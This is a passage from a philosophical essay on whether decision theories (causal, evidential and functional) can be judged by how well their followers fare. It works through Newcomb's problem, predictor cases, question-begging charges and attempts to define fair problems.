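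Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains and fills the box for those with a certain neural property, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. One-boxers are then rich because they have the property the predictor favours.

A defender of FDT can accept what Wells says about Blue and Green. Eye colour has nothing to do with how an agent decides, so a follower of FDT would take both boxes in Bluecomb. She would also take both if the neural property were merely correlated with one-boxing, as the lesion is with smoking. She takes one box only if the scan amounts to a model of how she decides. Bluecomb therefore shows that the richer group needn't be the more rational one, but it doesn't show that a forecast is as unrelated to how an agent decides as eye colour is.

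In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, attacks the idea that poor two-boxers lacked an opportunity to get more than $1,000. He draws on a thought experiment from the debate about free will. Someone does what she wants to do, but a bystander who can foresee her choices would have forced her to do it if she had been going to do otherwise. Philosophers who use such cases typically claim that she had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that nobody who accepts this claim can also say that poor two-boxers had no opportunity to get more than $1,000. He acknowledges that people may draw different lessons from this argument. A causal theorist can still say that poor two-boxers lacked the opportunity if she holds that the person in the thought experiment did have another opportunity.

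### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Gibbard and Harper's moral can sound as though the predictor is looking for irrational people. In an early dialogue by Yudkowsky, hosted on Read the Sequences, the two-boxer complains that the predictor rewards only people with "irrational dispositions". Greene distinguishes this from the more modest claim that the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, and that taking one box happens to be irrational.

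Greene argues that only the modest claim is defensible. The predictor decides whether to fill the box by predicting what the agent will take, not by judging whether she is rational. Suppose a friend has promised a causal theorist $5,000 if she leaves the $1,000 behind. She would then take one box for good causal reasons, the predictor would foresee it, and she would get the million without acting irrationally.

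Greene reads Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, as making only the modest claim. Lewis's wording doesn't fully fit this reading, since he describes the predictor as having a policy of pre-rewarding what is irrational by causal standards. In Newcomb's problem, rewarding one-boxing and rewarding irrationality amount to the same policy, because one-boxing is the only choice that CDT forbids. Greene advises causal theorists to admit that rational agents end up worse off in that problem, and not to excuse this by blaming the predictor for rewarding irrationality.

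Yudkowsky and Soares raise a similar objection themselves. They describe an "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only those followers. Their success there is no reason to adopt the theory. But Yudkowsky and Soares deny that Newcomb's predictor is like this, because she responds to the decision she foresees, not to how the agent reaches it. In their words, the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". They also say that a causal theorist begs the question if she dismisses a new theory by assuming that one-boxing is irrational.

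This refutes the claim that the predictor is biased against rational people, but the reply from unequal opportunities doesn't depend on that claim. It requires only that the predictor made more money available to one agent than to another before either chose. A causal theorist can agree that the predictor punishes two-boxers, and add that this is why two-boxers have less to choose from.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone can get the million by "predictably" taking one box. But an agent who takes one box gets nothing if the predictor has already forecast two-boxing. To get the million, she must already have been disposed to take one box when the predictor examined her, and the causal theorist holds that this is no longer up to her. Yudkowsky and Soares think the forecast depends on her decision in the sense that matters, but they would have to defend that claim separately, because the fact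 that the predictor rewards acts doesn't establish it.

### Lewis's standoff

Lewis wondered whether one-boxers, too, had to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. If so, the taunt would be useless to both sides. He concluded, with regret, that followers of EDT can consistently deny the moral.

His proof supposes that the predictor changes sides. She announces, convincingly, that she will now leave the million just when she forecasts whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and y her probability that it is there if she takes both, where "if" stands for ordinary conditional probability. The evidential value of one-boxing is x × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is y × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore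 irrational when x is less than y + 0.001, and two-boxing is irrational when x is greater than y + 0.001. This leaves three possibilities:

- One-boxing is irrational. The predictor then rewards it, so x is close to 1 and y is close to 0. But in that case x is far greater than y + 0.001, and one-boxing is rational.
- Two-boxing is irrational. The predictor then rewards it, so x is close to 0 and y is close to 1. But in that case two-boxing is rational.
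- The two are tied, so neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves the million. Then x and y are both 0, and two-boxing is better by $1,000, so they aren't tied.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. Anyone who expects an act to come with a large reward already in place has, by EDT's standard, an excellent reason to perform it. An evidential theorist therefore can never know, as she chooses, that only the choice she considers irrational comes with a fortune, whereas a causal theorist can. Lewis calls the result a standoff, in which two-boxers can consistently give the one-boxers' riches no weight as evidence of rationality while one-boxers consistently give them a great deal.

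The proof applies only partly to FDT. A predictor who models the agent's decision function can't convincingly promise to reward whatever FDT forbids, because the promise would make FDT recommend that act. But in the smoking lesion, the functional theorist smokes even though she knows that people who don't smoke, a choice she considers irrational, are far better off on average.

So the functional theorist already accepts that a background process can predictably favour people who choose badly, which an evidential theorist can deny. She can't object to this form of explanation when a causal theorist applies it to Newcomb's problem, so she has to argue that a forecast differs from a lesion.

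### What should a fair comparison hold fixed?

The causal theorist wants to compare choices with the same money on offer. How to do this is clear in Newcomb's problem, since two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains, but Gallow shows that it isn't clear in general. In one of his games, a player must open a black door or a white door. There is $100 behind whichever door a predictor expected her not to open, and the predictor is right 80% of the time.

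If the player opens the black door, she makes $20 on average. If she had opened the white door, with the money where it was, she would have made $80 on average. The same is true with the colours reversed. So if a choice is irrational whenever the alternative would have done better in the same circumstances, the player has no rational option.

Gallow's two-boxer tries to do better by choosing a door at random, with a 50% chance of each. This doesn't help if the predictor can foresee which door she will open, because she would still make only $20. She could imagine how she would do if she were unpredictable, but then she would be considering winnings she knows she won't get.

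In the end she gives up on equalising opportunities and instead measures how much more players gain from their choice than they would have gained from the alternative in the same circumstances. By this measure, opening either door loses $60, so both are permissible. Two-boxing adds $1,000 and one-boxing loses $1,000, so players should take both boxes. She compares one-boxers to an investor whose total wealth is poor evidence that he invests well, because he inherited most of it. She takes the wealth that people's choices create as the sign of rationality.

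Another of Gallow's games shows a drawback of this measure. Envelope Y contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time.

| | Average result | What the other envelope would have brought | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Gallow's two-boxer says that the player must take X because it loses less, even though people who take X end up with half as much as people who take Y. The one-boxer calls this silly. FDT recommends Y, since a functional theorist compares $10 for taking X with $20 for taking Y. The causal theorist can no longer say that X is better whatever the predictor did, because Y is better if the predictor expected X, so she can defend X only by relying on her measure of how much each choice loses.

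Other causal theorists don't have to follow her. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that causal theorists agree about taking both boxes because it is the dominant act, but disagree about many cases where no act dominates. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, even reject the principle that one should always choose the causally dominant act. They defend two-boxing instead by tying rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value. None of these theorists needs to appeal to agent success, but they don't all share one way of making comparisons fair.

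### Turning the argument on EDT

If the argument from riches fails only because opportunities are unequal, it should work in a case where everyone has the same opportunities. Several causal theorists have looked for such a case in which EDT's followers do worse.

In a case that Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008 and Wells describes, the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must bet either $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. A perfect predictor first tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, a bet on the Red Sox brings $2 and a bet on the Yankees brings $1. If she hears that it will lose, a bet on the Red Sox costs $1 and a bet on the Yankees costs $2. An evidential theorist therefore bets on the Red Sox either way and loses an average of 70 cents per game, while someone who always bet on the Yankees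 would gain an average of 70 cents.

Ahmed and Huw Price replied that this mixes two points of view. EDT doesn't recommend the Red Sox before the announcement, and after it, people who bet on the Red Sox do better than others who heard the same announcement. Wells agrees, and adds that once the agent learns that her bet will lose, CDT's advice depends on which bet she expects to make, so a causal theorist who knows this about herself can't count on always betting on the Yankees.

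Wells's own case, Newcomb Coin Toss, avoids that instability. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent can take the box for free or, absurdly, buy it for $3,000. After the coin has settled the contents, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy the box and sets a light:

- cheque in the box and a forecast that she takes it for free: light on
- bill in the box and a forecast that she buys it: light off
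- either of the other two combinations: a second fair coin decides

The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

Suppose the agent is sure that the predictor is right, and sees that the light is on. If she buys, the predictor foresaw it, and a box with a bill in it would have meant a light that was off. So the box must hold the cheque, and she makes $3,000. If she takes it for free, the chance of a cheque is only two in three, because the light would also have been on half the time with a bill in the box. Her expected gain is then 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off:

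| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

So an evidential theorist who looks will buy the box whatever she sees. Before looking, she can foresee this and regret it, because the contents don't depend on the light or the forecast. Always buying loses $2,000 on average (0.5 × $3,000 − 0.5 × $7,000), while always taking the box for free gains $1,000. So she pays $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The coin gives both the same odds, so Wells concludes that their decisions must explain the difference.

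In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that Wells has not described any single decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's with the same opportunities. He derives four problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well in each. He also offers his own case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities and do worse.

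As Weatherson explains the reply, the two agents are in different situations at the first stage. The evidential theorist expects to follow EDT when she sees the light, and the causal theorist expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen later. That evidence is relevant to whether to look.

Weatherson finds this unfair to Wells. In Newcomb's original problem, too, a causal theorist expects the opaque box to be empty and an evidential theorist expects it to be full. If a difference in what agents expect of themselves spoils a comparison, it also spoils the one that one-boxers devised the argument to make. An evidential theorist might answer that in Newcomb's problem the expectations concern the choice being assessed, whereas in Wells's case they concern a later one. That would save the original argument from Weatherson's objection, but only by adding another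 restriction on which riches count.

Weatherson offers a further case to avoid this dispute. A fair coin lands, and Chooser sees it. She says "Up" or "Down", and then a demon, who has already predicted her strategy, guesses how the coin fell. If what she says gives him no information, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
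|---|---|---|
| Heads, she says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, she says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, she says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, she says Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says Up on heads. On tails, an evidential theorist reasons that if she says Down, the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, so she gets 44. If she says Up, he will have foreseen that too, but he can't infer from it how the coin landed, so he guesses at random and she gets an average of 34. So she says Down, and she averages 42 over both results of the coin.

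A follower of Gallow's version of CDT says Up on tails as well, because Up has the higher total payoff across the two possible predictions (34 + 40 against 22 + 44). The demon then can't tell how the coin fell, so she sometimes collects the 400 and averages 127.

If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the evidential theorist would end up richer, although neither theory's advice about tails would change. The prize is available only on heads, where both theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes that comparing riches favours one theory or the other for reasons unrelated to how either guides the disputed choice. He is criticising the argument from riches as evidential theorists use it, and doesn't take his case to support Gallow's theory or count against EDT.

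In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) criticise that use of the argument with a simpler case. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is 90% reliable, green for release and red for torture. When he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors then erase his memory of the round. John is looking at a red light and knows he always makes the same choice when he sees one.

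If John doesn't pay, he is 90% confident that his captors will torture him. If he pays, he will see a red light more often, but it will be weaker evidence of torture because he may have rigged it himself in the first round. His confidence falls to 86.7% in a version where the lights also vary in brightness. Isaacs and Levinstein use this version to avoid a dispute about what John can infer from a light when he doesn't know which round he is in. EDT therefore recommends paying the dollar, although the captors torture payers exactly as often as non-payers.

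Isaacs and Levinstein say that the appeal to riches counts against EDT in their case, because people who reject EDT's advice end up a dollar or two better off. They agree with Ahmed that Wells's case is flawed, but think their own avoids the flaw. They also doubt that rival verdicts can settle much in general, since any sensible theory is optimal by its own standard. They refer readers to Terence Horgan and Adam Bales for more on the idea that many verdicts are defensible in some natural sense.

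### FDT in the same cases

None of these cases counts against FDT. Isaacs and Levinstein say that it agrees with CDT about John, because how the coin landed doesn't depend on his decision procedure. In Newcomb Coin Toss, the coin also determines what is in the box, independently of anything about the agent, so buying the box costs $3,000 under every policy and doesn't change its contents. A follower of FDT would look at the light, take the box for free and gain $1,000 on average, as the causal theorist does.

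She would also bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor told her. If her bet depended on the announcement, in some games every possible announcement would be false, so with a perfect predictor she has only two policies to compare. Always betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents per game on average, and always betting on the Red Sox loses the same amount. In one game out of ten she will hear that her bet is going to lose, and she will still bet $2 on the Yankees.

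An evidential theorist compares only people who have the same evidence. In Gallow's example, a friend reminds a one-boxer of Fred, who could see $1,000,000 in a transparent box, left the extra $1,000 behind and ended up richer than either of them. She replies that Fred had different evidence, so he faced a different choice and his wealth doesn't show that he chose better. A functional theorist can't give this reply, because she thinks Fred chose correctly. Greene points out that people who choose as Fred did, whom Arntzenius calls "insane", can taunt both evidential and causal theorists for ending up poorer in the transparent problem.

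FDT's defenders can use the argument from agent success more consistently than EDT's can. A causal theorist compares agents who have the same money in front of them, and an evidential theorist compares agents who have the same evidence. A functional theorist compares everyone who might face the problem, including those whom the predictor offered less and those who saw different evidence. But the causal theorist's original reply still applies fully, because the one-boxers in the functional theorist's comparison had more money to choose from.

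Weatherson says that his result doesn't count against the sort of view that Soares and Levinstein defend. In his game with the demon, a follower of FDT would choose her whole strategy as if the coin had not yet landed, so she would say Up on both results and average 127. If the prize of 400 were 50 instead, always saying Up would average 39.5, so she would switch to saying Down on tails and average 42. She does as well as possible on average in both versions. But when the coin lands tails, she sees this before she speaks, and her answer still depends on the size of a prize she could have won only on heads.

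## Whether the argument is circular, and where

An argument is circular, in the sense that matters here, if it has a premise that nobody would accept without already accepting the conclusion. Such an argument can't give anyone a reason to change their mind, even if all its premises are true. An argument can also beg the question against one opponent by relying on a premise she denies without giving her a reason to accept it. That is a lesser fault, since other people may accept the premise for their own reasons.

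The premise about payoffs has neither fault. A causal theorist agrees that FDT's followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. She can work this out using only her own ideas about causes, because each agent's way of deciding was already in place when the predictor examined the agent, and it helped cause the forecast. She objects to the bridging premise that agents' average payoffs determine which theory is right about which acts are rational.

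The premise that decision theories should be judged by how their followers fare isn't circular in its loose form, because people who weren't functional theorists have accepted versions of it. Gauthier published one about thirty years before functional decision theory (FDT) was named, and evidential theorists were using another in the 1970s. But the evidential theorists took it to support their own theory, so the loose premise doesn't lead to FDT by itself. To reach FDT, its defender has to say more exactly what she is scoring and how.

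In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares are "simply begging the question" when they claim that FDT appears superior in the classic cases. A causal theorist holds that two-boxing has more expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and an evidential theorist holds that abstaining has more in the smoking lesion. (MacAskill writes "smoking", but he must mean abstaining.) Causal, evidential and functional theorists all want to maximise expected utility but disagree about how to calculate it, so none of them can cite her own calculation as evidence that her method is correct.

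This complaint is fair to the passages where Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's followers get more utility "in expectation", but less so to their figures for average winnings, which anyone could check by counting money. If the appeal to those figures is circular, the circularity must come from the choice to score agents rather than acts, or from the rule for working out what an agent would have received.

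### Scoring agents or acts

Schwarz describes a blackmailer who could ruin the agent and demands one dollar, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent is certain she will never face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. FDT tells her to refuse, for the same reason as in mechanical blackmail. Schwarz replies that she can no longer choose to avoid being threatened. He then admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdict from neutral premises.

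A functional theorist sees no difference between scoring agents and scoring acts. When she evaluates refusing, she supposes that her decision function outputs "refuse" in response to a threat, and under that supposition a threat probably never arrives. Her score for refusing therefore already includes how well refusers do when the blackmailer leaves them alone. If her way of scoring acts is correct, we should expect the theory whose followers do best to recommend the right acts too.

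Everyone else needs a separate reason to judge an act by how well the agents fare. Gauthier offered one, the principle that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition. A person could accept that principle without ever having heard of decision functions, so an argument that used it openly would not be circular. It would still beg the question against a causal theorist, who thinks that a rational disposition can produce an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue for such a principle. They suggest, through a rhetorical question, that it would be strange for the correct theory to differ from the one that produces the best outcomes, and a causal theorist can deny that this would be strange.

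### Saying what an agent would have received

To say how much better an agent would have done under another theory, we need a rule for what else would have been different if she had followed it. Ordinary causation is enough to settle this in Newcomb's problem, but not in the psychological twin's dilemma.

Suppose an experimenter recruits pairs of twins and gives each pair a theory to follow. Twins with FDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, while twins with CDT defect and get $1,000 each. If she instead changes only one twin's theory, from one that makes her defect to one that makes her cooperate, that twin gets $1,000 less whatever the other does. Her winnings fall from $1,000 to nothing if the other defects, and from $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 if the other cooperates.

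A defender of FDT will object that the prisoners in the second experiment no longer reason alike, and that a follower of FDT who knew this would defect too. Both points are true, but they don't explain why the first experiment measures what FDT is worth to *one* prisoner. The functional theorist thinks it does because the prisoners share a decision function, so a different output would appear in both rooms. The causal theorist thinks the experimenter has changed two people, and that each has benefited from the change in the other. They accept the results of both experiments but disagree about which experiment to use, because only the functional theorist accepts subjunctive dependence as a guide to choice.

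Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the word "depends", which Yudkowsky and Soares use to define a fair problem. If they mean evidential dependence, Schwarz says, EDT will often do better than FDT. If they mean the kind of dependence that causal theorists recognise, a causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which she can't control. Schwarz allows that FDT may do better in many problems on some third reading, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

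Yudkowsky and Soares also use the payoffs to argue about which kind of dependence is the right one. They say that followers of CDT and EDT do worse because they imagine their options wrongly. CDT's followers, they argue, ignore correlations that they should keep, such as the one between act and forecast, and EDT's followers keep correlations that they should ignore. This diagnosis may well be correct. But if the only evidence that CDT's followers imagine their options wrongly is that they end up poorer, the diagnosis relies on the bridging premise and can't support it. If there is other evidence, a defender of FDT could argue from that directly and wouldn't need the payoffs.

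Schwarz doubts that payoffs could be any sign of what an agent would get by making a given choice. Suppose she can see that the second box is empty. In English, it is natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get an empty box. It is hard to see how other people's winnings, or her own in the long run, could bear on whether that is true.

### A theory for every measure

Caspar Oesterheld thinks this kind of difficulty is general. In his blog post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, he argues that decision theorists have no agreed measure for comparing their theories, even within a single problem. He suspects that finding one is "decision theory-complete", a term he adapts from computer science to mean that settling on a measure is probably about as hard as settling on a theory. His reason is that it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a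 plausible theory.

Matching a theory with a measure is easy, because one can turn a measure into a theory on which agents should do whatever scores highest, or use the value a theory assigns to acts as a measure. Someone who argues for a theory from its matching measure has therefore replaced a disagreement about theories with one about measures.

A defender of FDT objected to Oesterheld's thesis in an online discussion. He said that the utilities are a perfectly clear measure in the twin's dilemma. He also thought that an actual experiment could expose EDT as a bad theory. The experiment would use XOR blackmail, a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein.

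The agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how the agent would respond to a certain letter, which asks for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of the following holds:

- the rumour is false and the agent will pay on receiving the letter
- the rumour is true and the agent won't pay on receiving it

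The letter explains all this. An evidential theorist who receives it pays, since paying would mean that she has no termites. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, since paying doesn't affect whether they have termites.

Consider an experiment with a perfect predictor, 1,000 people who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, where half of each group have termites. Of the payers, the 500 with termites get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each, while the other 500 get a letter and pay $1,000 each. Of the refusers, the 500 with termites get a letter and lose $1,000,000 each, while the other 500 lose nothing. The average loss is $500,500 for payers and $500,000 for refusers, so refusers do better by $500. But if we count only people who received a letter, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

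An evidential theorist can accept every figure and say that the second comparison is the relevant one, because the person deciding whether to pay is holding a letter. Most people will think she is wrong, because the letter has no effect on the termites. This is a good reason, but it is about dependence and would be just as good if nobody ever ran the experiment. A causal theorist gives the same reason, so the case couldn't favour FDT over CDT anyway.

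Oesterheld hedges his thesis with "probably" and "fairly easy", and the thesis doesn't imply that all measures are equally good. But judging theories by how their followers fare doesn't single out FDT, because the policy-selecting version of CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe does as well as FDT in both of Newcomb's problems.

### Genetic decision theory

A critic on the forum LessWrong goes further and argues that comparing FDT with CDT by their results makes no sense. He classifies FDT as CDT without updating, applied to agents understood as algorithms, which may run in several places at once, rather than as particular physical things.

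In the twin's dilemma there is nothing to observe, so updating is irrelevant. The two theories differ there only on whether the person in the other room counts, for the purposes of decision, as the agent herself. The critic compares this to a dispute between two hedonistic utilitarians who agree that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which beings are conscious. The fact that they will often recommend different acts teaches us nothing about ethics.

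To show what can go wrong, he invents *genetic decision theory*, which identifies an agent with her genetic material. Identical twins then count as one agent, so if one cooperates, the other does too. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, so the theory recommends cooperating. Genetic decision theory therefore "outperforms" CDT against an identical twin exactly as FDT outperforms it against a psychological twin, but nobody would take this as a reason to think that an agent is her genes.

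The critic makes a similar point about EDT. If an evidential theorist can also think of herself as an algorithm, then in the smoking lesion she can reason that she would be smoking because her theory told her to, unlike the smokers from whom the correlation came. Her smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion, so she would smoke, and FDT would lose its advantage over EDT in that case. The critic thinks we should settle what an agent is before comparing theories, though he doesn't claim that it's wrong to think of agents as algorithms.

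Commenters replied that genetic decision theory does badly by any reasonable test. If its follower plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has the same genes but follows a different theory, she will cooperate, the other will defect, and she'll get nothing. Real identical twins often make different decisions, so anyone who treats herself and her twin as a single decision-maker is making a factual mistake, as her losses show. One commenter thought CDT's followers make the opposite mistake and are "delusional" in believing that the predictor contains no copies of them.

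The critic agreed that the genetic view is bad, but his reason was that it gets the twin's behaviour wrong, not that its followers score badly. He denied that CDT's followers are deluded. A causal theorist can know that the predictor contains a copy of her and still ignore the copy because she can't affect it.

He seems to be right about this. A causal theorist who faces a psychological twin expects the twin to defect, as she does, and the twin does defect. Inaccurate expectations are therefore an objection to genetic decision theory but not to CDT. But when the causal theorist considers cooperating, she refuses to suppose that her twin would cooperate too. Watching the twin could never show that she is wrong to refuse, because the two always do the same thing.

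The critic overstates his case when he says that the theories face different decision problems. In a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, functional decision theory recommends cooperating and causal decision theory recommends defecting, and the prisoner has to choose. She can see that the theories conflict without first deciding whether she is an algorithm. But she can't resolve the conflict by asking which theory leads to the better outcome if the answer depends on whether her twin's choice counts as hers.

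Another commenter suggested releasing followers of each theory into a simulated world of predictors, blackmailers and drivers, like the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Someone replied that the simulation's designer has to decide how often each kind of problem comes up. That decision will determine the winner unless one theory does at least as well as the others in every problem.

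### The same charge against causal decision theory

Causal theorists face a version of the same charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes CDT as the view that an account of rational choice *must* use causality to identify what makes a choice rational. Act success already relies on causality, so saying that the rational act is the one with the greatest expected act success just restates CDT. As an argument for CDT, that claim would be strictly circular, and more plainly so than the argument from utility.

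*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out that one can also draw the table for Newcomb's problem with columns for whether the forecast is right:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates here. If the predictor has a 99% chance of being correct whatever the agent does, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

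A causal theorist will object that the predictor's chance of being correct is not the same whatever the agent does. If the million is already in the box, she makes the predictor correct by taking one box and mistaken by taking both. If p is again the probability that the box is full, the predictor would be correct with probability p if she took one box and 1 − p if she took both. Two-boxing then comes out $1,000 ahead, as before. The objection is sound if "whatever the agent does" refers to what her act would cause, but someone who thought the predictor's accuracy should be held fixed would have no reason to accept it. So the dominance argument can persuade only people who are already inclined to hold the boxes' contents fixed, though there are very many of them.

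Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it begs the question to claim that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They allow such a claim when there is other evidence that the rewarded theory is flawed, and they think there is such evidence against EDT, because its followers do badly in the smoking lesion problem.

This is a good reply to anyone who uses the claim against FDT, but they are less careful about EDT. An evidential theorist could point out that the abstainers are richer on average and ask why anyone should call her performance poor.

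Still, the two sides don't have equal burdens. A causal theorist who merely declines to accept the argument from utility doesn't have to prove CDT, only to point out that the argument gives her no reason to accept its bridging premise. The counter-charge would matter much more if she claimed to have refuted FDT, and then she would need something better than act success.

### Stalemate, and what could end it

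In 1985, the philosopher Terence Horgan argued that the debate about Newcomb's problem had reached a stalemate. Schwarz credits him with observing that "if she took only box B, she would get a million" is true on one reading, at least when the predictor is highly reliable. On this "backtracking" reading, we suppose that she takes only box B and then adjust the past so that the predictor foresaw it. On the more usual reading, we leave the past as it was.

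This could lead to a stalemate, because each reading supports its own use. An agent deciding which reading to use might ask which would serve her better, but "would" has the same two readings. On the backtracking reading, she would do better by backtracking, since the box would then be full, but on the usual reading, which holds the contents of the box fixed, she would do better not to backtrack.

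*Decision Theory Anti-realism* maintains that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and that disagreements about it are more like debates over the best programming language than debates over the structure of benzene. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the stalemate between functional and causal decision theory, because the lack of an argument that would persuade every opponent doesn't show that both sides are equally right. Someone who distrusts all reasoning from past to future can't be persuaded by the fact that it has worked so far, yet few people conclude that such reasoning is no better than guessing.

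Perhaps a more basic norm could decide between the theories. The obvious candidate is that you shouldn't choose a course of action that is certain to turn out worse for you than another you could have chosen. In a forum post that Jesse Clifton co-wrote, the authors agree that everyone can accept this norm. They note that many arguments rely on it, including Dutch book arguments, which show that people with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets on which they are sure to lose. But they argue that such principles give little guidance about what to do.

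Representation theorems are another candidate. These are proofs that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of James Joyce's, which he meant to cover both causal and evidential theories. In Joyce's view, the two value prospects in the same way but judge acts from different perspectives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem applies to FDT as well. If so, it can't favour any of the three theories over the others.

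Schwarz doubts that the theorem applies to FDT. FDT's followers have to suppose mathematical falsehoods, which he thinks would leave their probabilities incoherent. Also, in the blackmail case, if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing, then probably no threat arrives and the agent never refuses anything. Both features conflict with conditions that the theorem places on supposing an act. If Schwarz is right, CDT has a kind of support that FDT still lacks, and this support doesn't depend on verdicts about predictors. He considers a representation theorem optional, though, and wouldn't hold its absence against FDT if Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't claimed to have one.

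MacAskill proposes a principle that does separate the theories. According to *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and certain what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields the most. Evidential theorists accept this as readily as causal theorists do, so an argument from it isn't circular, because it doesn't assume CDT. The principle counts against FDT in the transparent-box problem, where an agent who follows FDT sees $1,001,000 and leaves $1,000 of it behind. But it doesn't apply when box B is opaque, and functional theorists can reject it, since they think the agent should also consider the cases in which she would have seen an empty box.

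A premise won't persuade a theorist who rejects it, whether she is a functional theorist or a causal theorist, and causal theorists reject agent success as the standard. But someone can hold a principle for years without noticing that it conflicts with her decision theory. An argument for FDT would not beg the question against causal theorists if it started from a principle of this kind that they already held.

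## Limiting the comparison to fair problems

Everyone in this dispute seems to accept that a theory shouldn't lose credit just because someone sets out to punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to this idea when they limit their claim about FDT's success to fair problems. If they could define fairness in a way that a causal theorist accepts, we could at least compare the theories without favoring either.

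### Worlds rigged against a theory

Without some restriction on which problems count, no theory could win. Schwarz imagines a world where someone gives FDT's followers only bad options and CDT's followers very good ones. An engineer who wanted her machine to prosper there would do better not to make it follow FDT. In an online debate about FDT in 2026, a critic pointed out that academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt the theory, which will make you sad and so lower your utility. He also imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT. A defender replied that we learn nothing about FDT in particular from such stories, because for any theory one can describe a being who murders its followers and enriches everyone else.

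Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best in every setting. They describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts follows EDT, and another who gives it to anyone she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT's followers get neither payment, but these cases don't show which theory is better for making decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. The draft that Schwarz refereed had "actual and counterfactual behavior", which suits their own examples better. In mechanical blackmail, most refusers keep their money because of what they would have done if blackmailed, rather than anything they actually do.

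The wiki entry *Fair problem class* (Yudkowsky, 2017) words the condition differently, allowing payoffs to depend on agents' choices and policies but not directly on the algorithm that produces them. Paying $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. Paying the $10 only to agents who choose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet is unfair, since an agent who chose X for the money would get nothing for the same choice.

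By this definition, the predictor who rewards only followers of alphabetical decision theory is unfair. Newcomb's predictor gives those followers no special treatment. An alphabetical agent choosing between "both boxes" and "one box" would take both, and the predictor would leave box B empty, as it would for a causal decision theorist.

The idea of limiting the comparison to a class of problems is older than FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) made the limited claim that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate followers of his earlier theory "on a large class of problems".

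### Rewarding an act or a theory

Greene has a more exact condition, *theory-extensionality*. A problem meets it when the conditions for reward and punishment don't essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. He also requires that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. A problem in which a demon kills CDT's followers isn't theory-extensional, and Greene says their deaths don't count against CDT. He compares CDT in this case to a flu drug that does worse than a placebo because someone has poisoned every patient who took the drug and nobody else.

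Newcomb's problem is fair by this test. The predictor fills the box if she forecasts one-boxing, and we can state that condition without mentioning any decision theory.

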